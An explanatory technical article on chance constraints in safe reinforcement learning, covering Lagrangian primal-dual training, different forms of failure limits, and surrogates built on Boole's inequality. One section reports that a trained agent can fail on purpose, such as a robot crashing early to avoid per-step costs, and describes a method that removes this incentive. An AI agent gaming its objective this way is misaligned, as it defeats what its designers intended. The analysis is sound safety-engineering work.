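# Chance constraints on failure probability in safe reinforcement learning, optimised by primal-dual gradient descent

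## Background: rewards, policies and limits on failure

A chance constraint on failure requires a learning agent's probability of catastrophic failure to stay at or below a set limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. One common way to train it under such a constraint is primal-dual gradient descent, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward and adjusts the agent's behaviour and the penalty together. The behaviour shifts towards earning more reward after the penalty is subtracted, while the penalty rises when the agent fails more often than the limit allows and falls when it fails less often. The method matters most for machines whose mistakes are expensive. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is then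 too damaged to try again.

### States, actions and returns

A warehouse robot, for example, must reach a loading bay without crashing. Its *state* at each moment is its position and speed, together with the locations of the shelves and people. In each state it takes an *action*, here a motor command. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers θ, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in state s. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until the robot reaches the loading bay, runs out of time or crashes.

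The standard mathematical model of this problem is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is less restrictive than it seems. As Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past still matters.

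The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. When episodes have a known time limit, γ can be 1, as it is in the formulas below. In those formulas, τ is the full record of an episode, R(τ) is its return, and J(θ) is the average return over all episodes that policy θ might produce.

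Measuring safety requires a second quantity, F(θ), which is the probability that an episode under policy θ contains a *failure*. A failure is entry into a state that the designer has declared catastrophic, and the robot records it as a yes-or-no signal. The designer also sets δ, the largest acceptable value of F(θ). Because the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can't compute J(θ) or F(θ) from a formula and can only estimate them by running the robot and averaging over episodes.

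### The policy gradient

To improve a policy, the training program has to know which small change to θ raises J(θ). That direction is the gradient ∇J(θ), and the *policy gradient theorem* in its simplest form expresses it as an average over episodes:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The algorithm runs an episode, finds the change to θ that would have made the episode's actions more probable, and weights that change by the return. It then averages the weighted changes over many episodes, so the update favours actions from high-return episodes over actions from poor ones.

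The transition probabilities affect the return, but they do not appear in the formula. Murphy's derivation shows why. The probability of an episode is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, the gradient of the average return equals the average of R(τ) times the gradient of the log-probability of the whole episode. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ, so the other terms have a gradient of zero. The transition probabilities still affect how often each episode occurs, but running the robot samples episodes at the right frequencies without a model of the physics.

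We can check this with a single decision. Suppose the robot chooses at a fork between a short aisle that earns 10 on average and a long way round that earns 6, and θ is the log-odds of choosing the short aisle. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for the short aisle and −½ for the long way. Weighting these gradients by the returns and averaging gives ½ · 10 · ½ − ½ · 6 · ½ = 1. This calculation uses only the returns and the robot's own probabilities. Differentiating the average return directly gives 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the short aisle, which is also 1 at p = ½.

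The average must be over episodes from the current policy, so each update needs fresh data. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, warns that further steps on one old batch of episodes are not guaranteed to improve the policy and usually make it worse. Murphy calls the formula above the likelihood ratio or score function estimator, and keeps "policy gradient theorem" for a version that averages over states instead of whole episodes.

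### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

The policy gradient maximises whatever reward the designer supplies, so the obvious way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty for each one. The trouble lies in choosing its size. Take three policies for the warehouse robot, with invented numbers:

| Policy | Average return before any penalty | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 10 | 5% |
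| Long way round | 6 | 0.1% |
| Stay put | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the failure limit δ is 1%. With a penalty of 50 per crash, the short aisle is worth 7.5 on average and the long way 5.95, so the robot takes the short aisle and crashes 5% of the time, five times the limit. With a penalty of 100, it takes the long way. The switch happens at a penalty of about 82, where the failure probability drops from 5% to 0.1%. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best plan until 6,000, above which the best plan is never to leave the charging point. No penalty makes a plan with a failure probability of exactly 1% the only best one. The thresholds also depend on the size of the rewards. If every reward doubles, a penalty of 100 no longer keeps the robot out of the short aisle.

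A real policy network can vary its behaviour more finely than this, which smooths some of the jumps. But the penalty still affects the failure probability only through the choice of policy, so that probability depends on what every alternative policy would have earned. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, consider a bonus for each step that the agent spends in a safe region, instead of a penalty. They find no straightforward relation between the size of the bonus and the probability of staying safe, and they warn that a large bonus can produce policies that are safe because they never reach the goal. Tuning by hand is slow and takes expert knowledge of the particular task.

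Penalties can work in principle. For a relaxed form of the problem, Paternain and colleagues show that varying the weight on safety gives the same trade-offs as varying the probability limit. A suitable weight therefore exists, but nobody knows it beforehand, whereas a designer can specify a limit such as "at most one crash in a hundred runs".

### The constrained problem and its price

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with one or more costs in addition to the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limits. A failure limit fits this mould if the cost is 1 on entry into a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise, and if failure ends the episode. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its average is the failure probability. Bharadhwaj and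 colleagues set up their problem in this way. With a single limit, it reads:

maximise J(θ) subject to F(θ) ≤ δ

Gradient steps on J(θ) alone would ignore the limit. The classical remedy is to fold the limit into the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ · (F(θ) − δ)

The Lagrangian subtracts λ for each unit by which a policy exceeds the limit and adds λ for each unit by which it falls below. For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is also the best policy under a fixed penalty of λ per failure, because the leftover term λδ is the same for all policies. Here, however, λ is a variable, and the constraint determines its value. Suppose an adversary could choose λ after seeing the policy, to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeded the limit, the adversary would raise λ without bound and push L towards minus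 infinity. The adversary could do no better than λ = 0 against a policy within the limit, which leaves L = J(θ). Maximising over θ against this adversary is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write their objective in this form, as a maximum over policies of a minimum over λ ≥ 0.

Reversing the order gives the *dual function*, which is the best value of the Lagrangian over all policies at a given price:

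d(λ) = max over θ of L(θ, λ)

For the robot, with δ = 1%, the short aisle contributes 10 − 0.04λ, the long way 6 + 0.009λ and staying put 0.01λ. At each λ, d(λ) is the highest of these three lines. d(λ) is lowest where the first two lines cross, at λ ≈ 81.6, with a value of 6.73.

The dual function d(λ) is convex in general. For any one policy, J(θ) and F(θ) are fixed numbers, so L is a straight line in λ that starts at J(θ) when λ = 0 and has slope δ − F(θ). The dual function is the maximum of all these lines at each λ, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This holds however complicated the dependence of J and F on a neural network's weights. Finding the best λ is therefore an easy one-dimensional problem, and the difficulty is in the maximisation over policies that each value of d(λ) requires.

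The dual function also never falls below the return of a policy that respects the limit, since the penalty term cannot lower such a policy's score and may raise it. Its minimum is therefore an upper bound on the return achievable in the constrained problem. In the warehouse, the robot can reach this bound by choosing its route at random at the start of each episode. If it takes the short aisle 18% of the time and the long way otherwise, it fails in 1% of episodes and its average return is 6.73. Without random choice, its best permitted return is 6, and the difference of 0.73 is the *duality gap*. The multiplier at the minimum, 81.6, is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 1% to 2% would add about 0.82. At exactly that multiplier, however, the short aisle, the long way and every random mixture of the two score the same, so the multiplier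 alone does not determine which of them the robot should use.

All this assumes that the best λ is finite. The usual guarantee is *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to fail strictly less often than the limit allows, F(θ) < δ. The line of such a policy slopes upwards, so d(λ) must eventually rise and its minimum lies at a finite λ. The policy's margin below the limit also bounds the best λ. The long way round has a margin of 0.9 percentage points and earns 4 less than the best unconstrained policy, so the best λ is at most 4/0.009, or about 444. If every available policy failed more than 1% of the time, all the lines would slope downwards and λ would grow indefinitely. To find a safe policy in practice, Paternain and colleagues similarly need some policy to beat their tightened safety requirement by a positive margin.

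### Origins

Chance constraints originated in a study of heating oil production. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) examined how to schedule production when demand varies with the weather. According to a later account, *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, aimed to meet all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could supply, as had already happened several times. The modellers first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but found that this assumed too much foresight and malice on nature's part. They wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out the general method, which *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing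 under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) described as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits".

The theory of constrained decision processes developed separately, to deal with controllers that have several objectives, such as keeping both delays and losses low in a queue. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives a Lagrangian approach for processes with countably many states. A year later, Altman brought the wider theory together in a book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

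In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) defined risk as the probability of entering an error state and looked for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold. They tested their method on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, a task that control engineers had earlier posed with chance constraints. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) trained policies under a chance constraint by policy gradient and updated the Lagrange multiplier alongside. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) were therefore not the first to combine these techniques when they put a chance constraint on the probability of failure and optimised it by primal-dual gradient descent. They added a learned failure predictor designed to overestimate that probability.

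## How the limit on failure probability is written

A 5% limit on failure probability can apply to each step or to each episode, and some designers limit the average cost of an episode instead. A policy can satisfy one version and badly break another. For example, the warehouse robot might now have episodes of exactly 25 steps and a walkway for people that it must not enter. Any entry is a failure. Unlike a crash, an entry doesn't stop the robot, which may drive out again or stay. Each step in the walkway has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

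### Five forms of the limit

Let S be the set of safe states, and number the steps from 0 to T, so that an episode has T + 1 of them. The *per-step constraint* requires P(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ at each step t separately. The *joint chance constraint* requires the robot to be safe at every step of the same episode:

P(sₜ ∈ S for all t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ

The limit on failure probability is written F(θ) ≤ δ. Paternain and colleagues use this form and note that it is stricter than the per-step version in earlier work.

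An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average total cost of an episode to at most d, E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, where c is the cost of a step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the most popular forms, because it has the same structure as the expected return. In the survey's version, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the costs have their own discount factor.

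A *budget constraint* limits how often the total cost exceeds d. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) write it as P(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ and learn policies for it by tracking how much of the budget remains. The constraint is equivalent to requiring that the 1 − δ quantile of the total cost be at most d. For example, if at least 95% of episodes cost no more than 3, then the 95% quantile is at most 3. With d = 0, the budget constraint becomes the joint chance constraint, since a single step in the walkway exceeds the budget.

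*Conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost of the worst α% of episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a constraint that sets an upper limit on this average.

The table applies all five to three invented policies, with δ = 5%. The first policy crosses the corner of the walkway for one random step in every episode. The second is in the walkway for ten random steps in one episode out of ten. The third spends all 25 steps in the walkway, but only in one episode out of 25.

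| Limit | One step, every episode | Ten steps, 1 episode in 10 | All 25 steps, 1 episode in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step unsafe at most 5% of the time | 4%, met | 4%, met | 4%, met |
| At most 5% of episodes contain a failure | 100%, broken | 10%, broken | 4%, met |
| Average total cost at most 1 | 1, met | 1, met | 1, met |
| Total cost above 3 in at most 5% of episodes | 0%, met | 10%, broken | 4%, met |
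| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 3 | 1, met | 10, broken | 20, broken |

The per-step and expected-cost constraints don't distinguish between these policies, although their failure probabilities range from 4% to 100%. The corner-clipping policy fails in every episode but meets every limit except the one on failure probability. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object to expected-cost constraints because they can allow a violation in every episode if each is small enough, whereas in autonomous driving a single collision is unacceptable.

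*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection and favours a separate constraint at every state. In a continuous state space, that requires infinitely many constraints and, in theory, infinitely many multipliers. The joint chance constraint is a single constraint on the whole episode, so it needs only one multiplier.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the failure signal over the worst fraction α of episodes, is useful when some failures are much worse than others, but it adds nothing when the signal is yes-or-no. In that case, if the failure probability F is at most α, the average is F/α, so a limit on it is a rescaled limit on F.

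### Counting each failure once

Expected costs have a large practical advantage because they add up step by step. As Lu and Yi note, a problem with known transition probabilities and limits on expected costs reduces to a linear program. A failure probability depends on the whole episode, but it can be written as an expected cost if the cost counts each failed episode exactly once.

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, so the expected cost is E[N]. If failure ends the episode, E[N] equals F(θ), as explained earlier. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this identity, with an undiscounted cost, for tasks in which unsafe states end the episode.

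If the episode continues after a failure, the designer can add a "has failed" flag to the state. The flag fₜ is 0 until the first unsafe step and 1 from then on. The cost of a step is the change in the flag, fₜ − fₜ₋₁, with the flag at 0 before the episode begins. These changes add up to the flag's final value, so the total cost is 1 if the robot ever failed and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is again F(θ). The flag has to be part of the state because entering the walkway has a cost of 1 the first time and 0 afterwards. With the flag included, the next state and cost depend only on the current state and action, and the joint chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost in a constrained Markov decision process.

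The flag also changes the best policy. Once the robot has entered the walkway, further entries add nothing to the cost, so the best policy can drive along the walkway for the rest of the episode if that is quicker. A designer who cares about repeated entries needs a separate limit on them.

Without the flag, the expected count and the failure probability can be far apart. An episode that fails contains at least one unsafe step and at most T + 1, so

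F(θ) ≤ E[N] ≤ (T + 1) · F(θ)

The policies in the table reach both ends of this range. The corner-clipper and the policy that occasionally stays for the whole episode both have an expected count of 1, but their failure probabilities are 1 and 0.04 respectively.

Discounting causes the opposite error by giving late failures too little weight. With γ = 0.95, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A robot that crashed at step 100 in every episode would pass a limit of 1% on its discounted failure count. Postponing a crash by 14 steps about halves its weight, so training can lower the count by delaying crashes instead of preventing them. Most reinforcement learning software discounts rewards by default, so the designer must either leave the failure count undiscounted or adjust the limit to account for discounting.

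### A surrogate from Boole's inequality

Paternain and colleagues leave the state without a flag and tighten the limit instead. Their argument rests on *Boole's inequality*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to the events "unsafe at step t", it gives

F(θ) ≤ P(s₀ ∉ S) + P(s₁ ∉ S) + … + P(s_T ∉ S)

If the sum on the right is at most δ, so is the failure probability. Dividing by the number of steps turns this into a condition on average safety:

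(1/(T + 1)) · Σₜ P(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1)

The left side is the expected share of steps that the robot spends in safe states. This is an average return with a reward of 1/(T + 1) for each safe step, so standard algorithms can handle it.

For T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the robot must be safe in 99.9505% of its steps on average. That allows one unsafe step in 2,020, or 0.05 per episode. How often episodes may actually fail under this rule depends on how the unsafe steps cluster:

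- If each step carries the same small risk independently of the others, the failure probability can be 4.88%, so the surrogate loses almost nothing.
- If each failure lasts ten steps, at most 0.5% of episodes can fail.
- If the robot breaks down at a random step and stays in an unsafe state until the end, a failure takes up 51 steps on average and only about 0.1% of episodes can fail.

The surrogate is therefore very conservative for failures that last, unless the designer ends the episode at the first failure or counts that failure only once.

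Control engineers have long used Boole's inequality to replace a joint constraint over many steps with a separate constraint on each step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) describes this history and mentions methods that reallocate the permitted risk among the steps to make the constraints less conservative. The surrogate of Paternain and colleagues limits only the average risk across steps, so it needs no such allocation. Training can concentrate all the permitted risk in the two or three steps where the robot passes a dangerous corner.

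A stricter limit might also leave no permitted policy. Paternain and colleagues show that this can't happen if some policy fails in no more than δ/(T + 1) of its episodes, which in the example is one in 2,020. A policy that fails in more episodes may still meet the limit if its failures are brief.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same rule as a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe one, with a total of at most zero. Without discounting, this guarantees the joint constraint. Discounting allows an excess that shrinks in proportion to δT(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1. In the example with γ = 0.99, the guarantee slips from 5% to 8.6%. To restore it, the paper replaces the constant δ/(T + 1) by

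δγᵀ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)

which lowers it here from 0.000495 to 0.000287.

### The discounted surrogate and its time limit

Some tasks have no natural end, and for these Paternain and colleagues use a discounted version of the surrogate. The designer picks a step T up to which the guarantee should hold and requires

Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) − δγᵀ

where the sum now runs over all future steps. A robot that was always safe would score exactly 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted total of unsafe steps may be at most δγᵀ. Every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ. The plain sum of the unsafe probabilities up to T is therefore at most δγᵀ/γᵀ = δ, and Boole's inequality does the rest.

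With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.001 and safety required up to step 100, the discounted safety total can fall short of its maximum of 20 by no more than 0.0000059. Because step 0 has full weight, the probability of being unsafe there must stay below six in a million, about 170 times stricter than the limit the designer wanted. At step 100, that probability may be as high as the intended one in a thousand.

The constraint weakens quickly after step 100. It allows a 17% probability of being unsafe at step 200, if the robot is safe at every other step. It also allows a robot to be safe until step 293 and then unsafe forever, in every run. A longer guarantee requires either a larger T, which makes the constraint on early steps even stricter, or a γ closer to 1. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) applies the same relaxation to robots that cannot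 be returned to a starting position between runs, and its guarantee also ends at a chosen step.

Paternain and colleagues tested the discounted surrogate with γ = 0.95 on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal past five obstacles. They set a separate limit of 0.1% on the probability of hitting each obstacle, rather than one limit on hitting any of them. By Boole's inequality, the probability of hitting at least one is then no more than 0.5%. After 40,000 training iterations, the agent was safer than required in a test of 500 runs, though that is barely enough to measure a probability of one in a thousand. Each limit also has its own multiplier. The multiplier was 1.128 for an obstacle in the middle of the map that was easy to go round, and 2.835 for one close to the goal that forced a long detour. When the experimenters fixed all five multipliers at the lower value, the agent missed the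 required safety level, and when they fixed them all at the higher value, it stayed safe but earned less reward.

### The reward lost to the surrogate

Any policy that satisfies the undiscounted surrogate also satisfies the joint constraint, but the surrogate excludes some policies that satisfy the joint constraint, and the best of these might have a higher return. Chen and colleagues bound this possible loss in return with a third, looser constraint, which requires average per-step safety of only 1 − δ. Every policy that meets the joint constraint also meets this one, because at least 1 − δ of its episodes are safe at every step, which makes its average share of safe steps at least 1 − δ. The best return under the joint constraint therefore lies between the best returns under the surrogate and the looser constraint.

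The strict and loose averages differ only in their thresholds, 1 − δ/(T + 1) and 1 − δ, which are δT/(T + 1) apart. The multiplier of the strict problem limits how much return each unit of relaxation can add. If J_joint and J_sur are the best returns under the joint constraint and the surrogate, and λ_sur is the best multiplier for the surrogate, then

J_sur ≤ J_joint ≤ J_sur + λ_sur · δT/(T + 1)

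The proof relies on the absence of a duality gap (strong duality) in problems with limits on average costs. It also assumes that the policy network can represent any policy, and a less flexible network adds an error term.

For T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the loss in return is at most 0.0495 times λ_sur. If one percentage point of average safety were worth 0.3 in return, λ_sur would be 30 and the surrogate could reduce the return by at most about 1.5. The true loss may be much smaller, because the loose constraint permits an average of 5.05 unsafe steps per episode and the strict one only 0.05. A smaller δ shrinks the factor δT/(T + 1), but it can also raise λ_sur. In simulated navigation, Chen and colleagues saw the bound tighten with stricter safety when the policy was flexible, but not in another navigation task with a cruder policy.

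They compared the two forms most directly on the same navigation tasks, where they trained policies with a range of fixed penalties on either the share of unsafe steps or the failure probability. They ran each policy for 500 episodes. At equal safety, the policies trained with a penalty on failure probability had higher average returns.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below a threshold throughout the descent, with a required probability of 95%. Without a constraint, it did so in 84.3% of descents. An average-safety constraint raised this to 89.0%, and two versions of their method for the joint constraint reached 93.3% and 95.3%. Any policy that met the surrogate tightened by Boole's inequality would have been safe in at least 95% of descents, so the 89.0% does not show a weakness in the inequality. Either the average-safety constraint used a looser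 threshold or training did not meet it.

On CarGoal1, a standard driving benchmark, the joint method was safe in 99.1% of runs with a return of 14.6, while the method with the average-safety constraint was safe in 89.4% with a return of 7.9. The methods also use different learning algorithms, so the form of the constraint may account for only part of the gap.

### Constraints without a time limit

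Over an infinite horizon, even a tiny constant risk per step makes failure certain. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps. The undiscounted surrogate does not solve this problem, because the risk it permits per step, δ/(T + 1), goes to zero as T grows.

An infinite-horizon joint constraint can therefore be met only if the risk of violation falls over time. Cordiano and colleagues formalise this with two extra state variables, which record whether the system has been safe so far and whether the current step is its first violation. A first violation can happen at only one step, so the probabilities of it happening at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on add up exactly to the failure probability. These probabilities must fall towards zero fast enough for the infinite sum to stay below δ.

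Control theorists often ensure this by assuming that random disturbances never exceed some maximum size. Cordiano and colleagues show that this assumption isn't necessary. Suppose the controller pulls the system towards a safe resting point, and the system's average squared distance from that point shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The chance of being far enough away to be unsafe then shrinks at least as fast, so the sum of these chances over all steps is finite. Disturbances of unlimited size can satisfy this condition if they weaken as the system settles.

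A further difficulty is that the best action in a given position changes over time, because the method discounts the running costs but not failures. The running costs need a discount to keep their infinite sum finite, but a discounted failure count would no longer equal the failure probability. In the Lagrangian, a cost at step t has weight γᵗ, while a failure has weight λ at any step. The penalty for failure therefore grows as 1/γᵗ relative to the running costs. With γ = 0.95, it is 4.7 times as high at step 30 as at the start. Cordiano and colleagues add the current discount factor, γᵗ, to the state, so the policy can account for time without remembering the whole history.

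Their method requires a model of how the system moves. A neural network learns the best attainable cost for each state and multiplier, and the program then looks up the right multiplier for a given starting point. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to drive round a rectangular obstacle to a target, with a failure limit of 10%. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, at an average cost of 528. A predictive controller that planned against 25 randomly drawn disturbances hit it in 17% of runs, at a cost of 672. Each run lasted 30 steps, so the test doesn't show whether the learned policy is safe over an unlimited time.

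Of 185 starting points across the map, 168 had measured failure rates within the limit, 11 had rates between 10% and 20%, and six had higher rates, up to 71%. Cordiano and colleagues suggest that approximation errors or too few training samples may explain the rates above the limit.

Part of the policy's improvement over the predictive controller came from the failed runs. Once the vehicle had hit the obstacle, the constraint no longer restricted the policy for the rest of that run, so the policy took the path to the target that minimised the objective.

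### When failure is cheaper than success

The same indifference can arise before a failure, because a joint chance constraint can make it worthwhile to fail on purpose when failed episodes have a low cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single decision between two actions. One action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer requires a success probability of at least 25%, so the failure limit δ is 75%.

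Always choosing the costly action succeeds in 50% of episodes at an average cost of 1. The optimal policy under the standard constraint instead chooses each of the two actions with probability 0.5. It succeeds in exactly 25% of episodes and halves the average cost to 0.5. All of the saving comes from episodes in which it takes the free action, which always fails. In the Lagrangian, the free action has a total of λ and the costly action a total of 1 + λ/2, so the free action has the lower total for any λ below 2.

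This matters most in tasks where each step is penalised and failure stops the penalties. A robot that loses a point for every second until delivery can improve its return by crashing early. The incentive to crash is weaker if most of the reward comes from the delivery, because crashing forfeits that reward.

Schmid and colleagues explain that if only failed episodes were left out of the average cost, a robot in the middle of an unusually high-cost episode could remove that cost from the average by crashing. Their method also leaves out safe episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold, so the robot gains nothing by crashing during one. The omitted safe episodes don't count towards the safety requirement either, and the remaining safe episodes must still make up the required share of all episodes.

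In the two-action example, always choosing the costly action now does as well as tossing the coin. It succeeds in half of all episodes, and the method can drop half of those successes. This leaves a success share of 25% and a cost of 0.25 per episode, the same as for the coin-tossing policy with its failures removed. Failing deliberately no longer gives an advantage, but the two policies are tied. A second optimisation can break the tie by picking the safest policy among those with the lowest cost.

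The controller extends the state to include the cost so far and whether the episode has failed. A final artificial step determines whether the episode counts. Schmid and colleagues prove that the result is again a constrained Markov decision process.

In one test, a simulated delivery robot had to reach a target with at least 60% probability while using as little drive effort as possible. Failure meant entering a forbidden area or not arriving in time. Under the standard constraint, the robot sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new constraint, it took a shorter, riskier route and failed only by accident. Across 1,000 simulations, the average drive effort for a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

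The average costs in four test layouts, again with a required success probability of 60%, show the same pattern:

| Layout | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Narrow slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

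Failed runs under the standard constraint had a cost below 1 because the robot had hardly moved. Under the new method, failed robots had usually used several units of effort trying to get through. Averaged over all runs, the standard policies had a lower cost in every layout, as they must if failed runs count towards the cost. But in the slit layout, loosening the failure limit under the standard constraint did not reduce the cost of successful runs and only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start.

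The extra state adds computation. Schmid and colleagues solved the problem by dynamic programming on a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels. This took between 80 and 110 seconds for each value of λ. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning, with gradient steps on λ, which took between 91 and 132 minutes per layout. Those policies did better than the grid method only in the simple layout. In the slit layout, they never learned to use the gap, and successful runs had a cost of 16.30 instead of 14.31.

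## How the policy and the multiplier are updated together

Once the limit is written as F(θ) ≤ δ, training has to find both a policy and the multiplier λ for which that policy is the best choice. The primal-dual gradient method starts with a guess at each, often an untrained policy and λ = 0, and improves them over thousands of short rounds. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer alternative, describes this method as the canonical gradient-based approach to constrained Markov decision processes.

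### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with the current policy. The training program records the return of each episode and whether it failed.
2. The program estimates the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ at the current λ, and moves the policy a short way uphill: θ ← θ + η_θ · ∇L(θ, λ).
3. It estimates the failure probability F as the share of episodes that failed.
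4. It changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation: λ ← max(0, λ + η(F − δ)).

Here η_θ and η are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives step 4 in the same form, with an expected cost in place of F.

An ordinary policy-gradient program can do step 2 if it applies a penalty of λ at the moment of failure, because at a given λ the Lagrangian ranks policies in the same way as a fixed penalty of λ per failure. Better estimators exist, however. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a similar change turns standard training algorithms into constrained ones with little extra code.

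The policy step therefore depends on the price but not on the limit, which enters only in step 4.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A courier robot can take a safe road, which earns 6 on average, or a shortcut, which earns 10 but ends in a crash one time in ten. Its policy has a single adjustable number, the probability p of taking the shortcut. The average reward is then 6 + 4p and the failure probability is 0.1p. With a failure limit of δ = 0.05, the Lagrangian is

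L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.1p − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.1λ)p

The best policy that satisfies the constraint takes the shortcut half the time (p* = 0.5) and has an expected reward of 8. The gradient with respect to p is 4 − 0.1λ, which is zero only at λ* = 40. At this value, the penalty for the shortcut's 10% crash risk is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which equals the extra reward from taking the shortcut.

Suppose that p is 0.8 and λ is 30, with step sizes of 0.01 for the policy and 1 for the multiplier. The gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, so p rises to 0.81. The failure probability was 8%, three percentage points over the limit, so λ rises to 30.03. The courier now takes the shortcut slightly more often, even though it was already crashing too often, because a λ of 30 is too small to make the gradient negative. The policy will shift away from the shortcut only after λ has risen further.

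### Why the violation is the right step for λ

Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual function d(λ), the best value of the Lagrangian at each price. If θ*(λ) is the policy that attains this best value, the slope of the dual function is

d′(λ) = δ − F(θ*(λ))

This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which gives the slope of the maximum of a family of functions. A small rise in λ changes the Lagrangian of the current best policy by δ − F per unit of λ. It may also change which policy is best, but that has no first-order effect on d(λ), because the Lagrangian is flat around its maximum. The slope of d(λ) is therefore δ − F, and a step of size η against it gives λ − η(δ − F), which equals λ + η(F − δ).

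For the courier, the best policy when λ is below 40 is always to take the shortcut, so d(λ) = 10 − 0.05λ. When λ is above 40, the best policy is never to take the shortcut, so d(λ) = 6 + 0.05λ. The slopes of −0.05 and +0.05 match the formula for failure probabilities of 10% and zero. Descent from either side leads to λ = 40, where d(λ) is 8, the highest reward the constraint permits.

At λ = 40, every value of p scores the same and the dual function has a corner. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes such ties by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's actions are. The bonus makes the best policy unique for every λ, so the dual function has a well-defined slope everywhere. With a bonus weight of 1, the courier's best p would fall from 0.525 at λ = 39 to 0.475 at λ = 41, instead of jumping from 1 to 0.

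In practice, the program never has the exact best policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the constraint violation of a nearly best policy still works as an approximate slope of the dual function d(λ). The Lagrangian of any fixed policy is a straight line in λ that never rises above d(λ). If the policy's line is at most β below d(λ) at the current λ, the step points towards the best multiplier unless d(λ) is already within β of its minimum.

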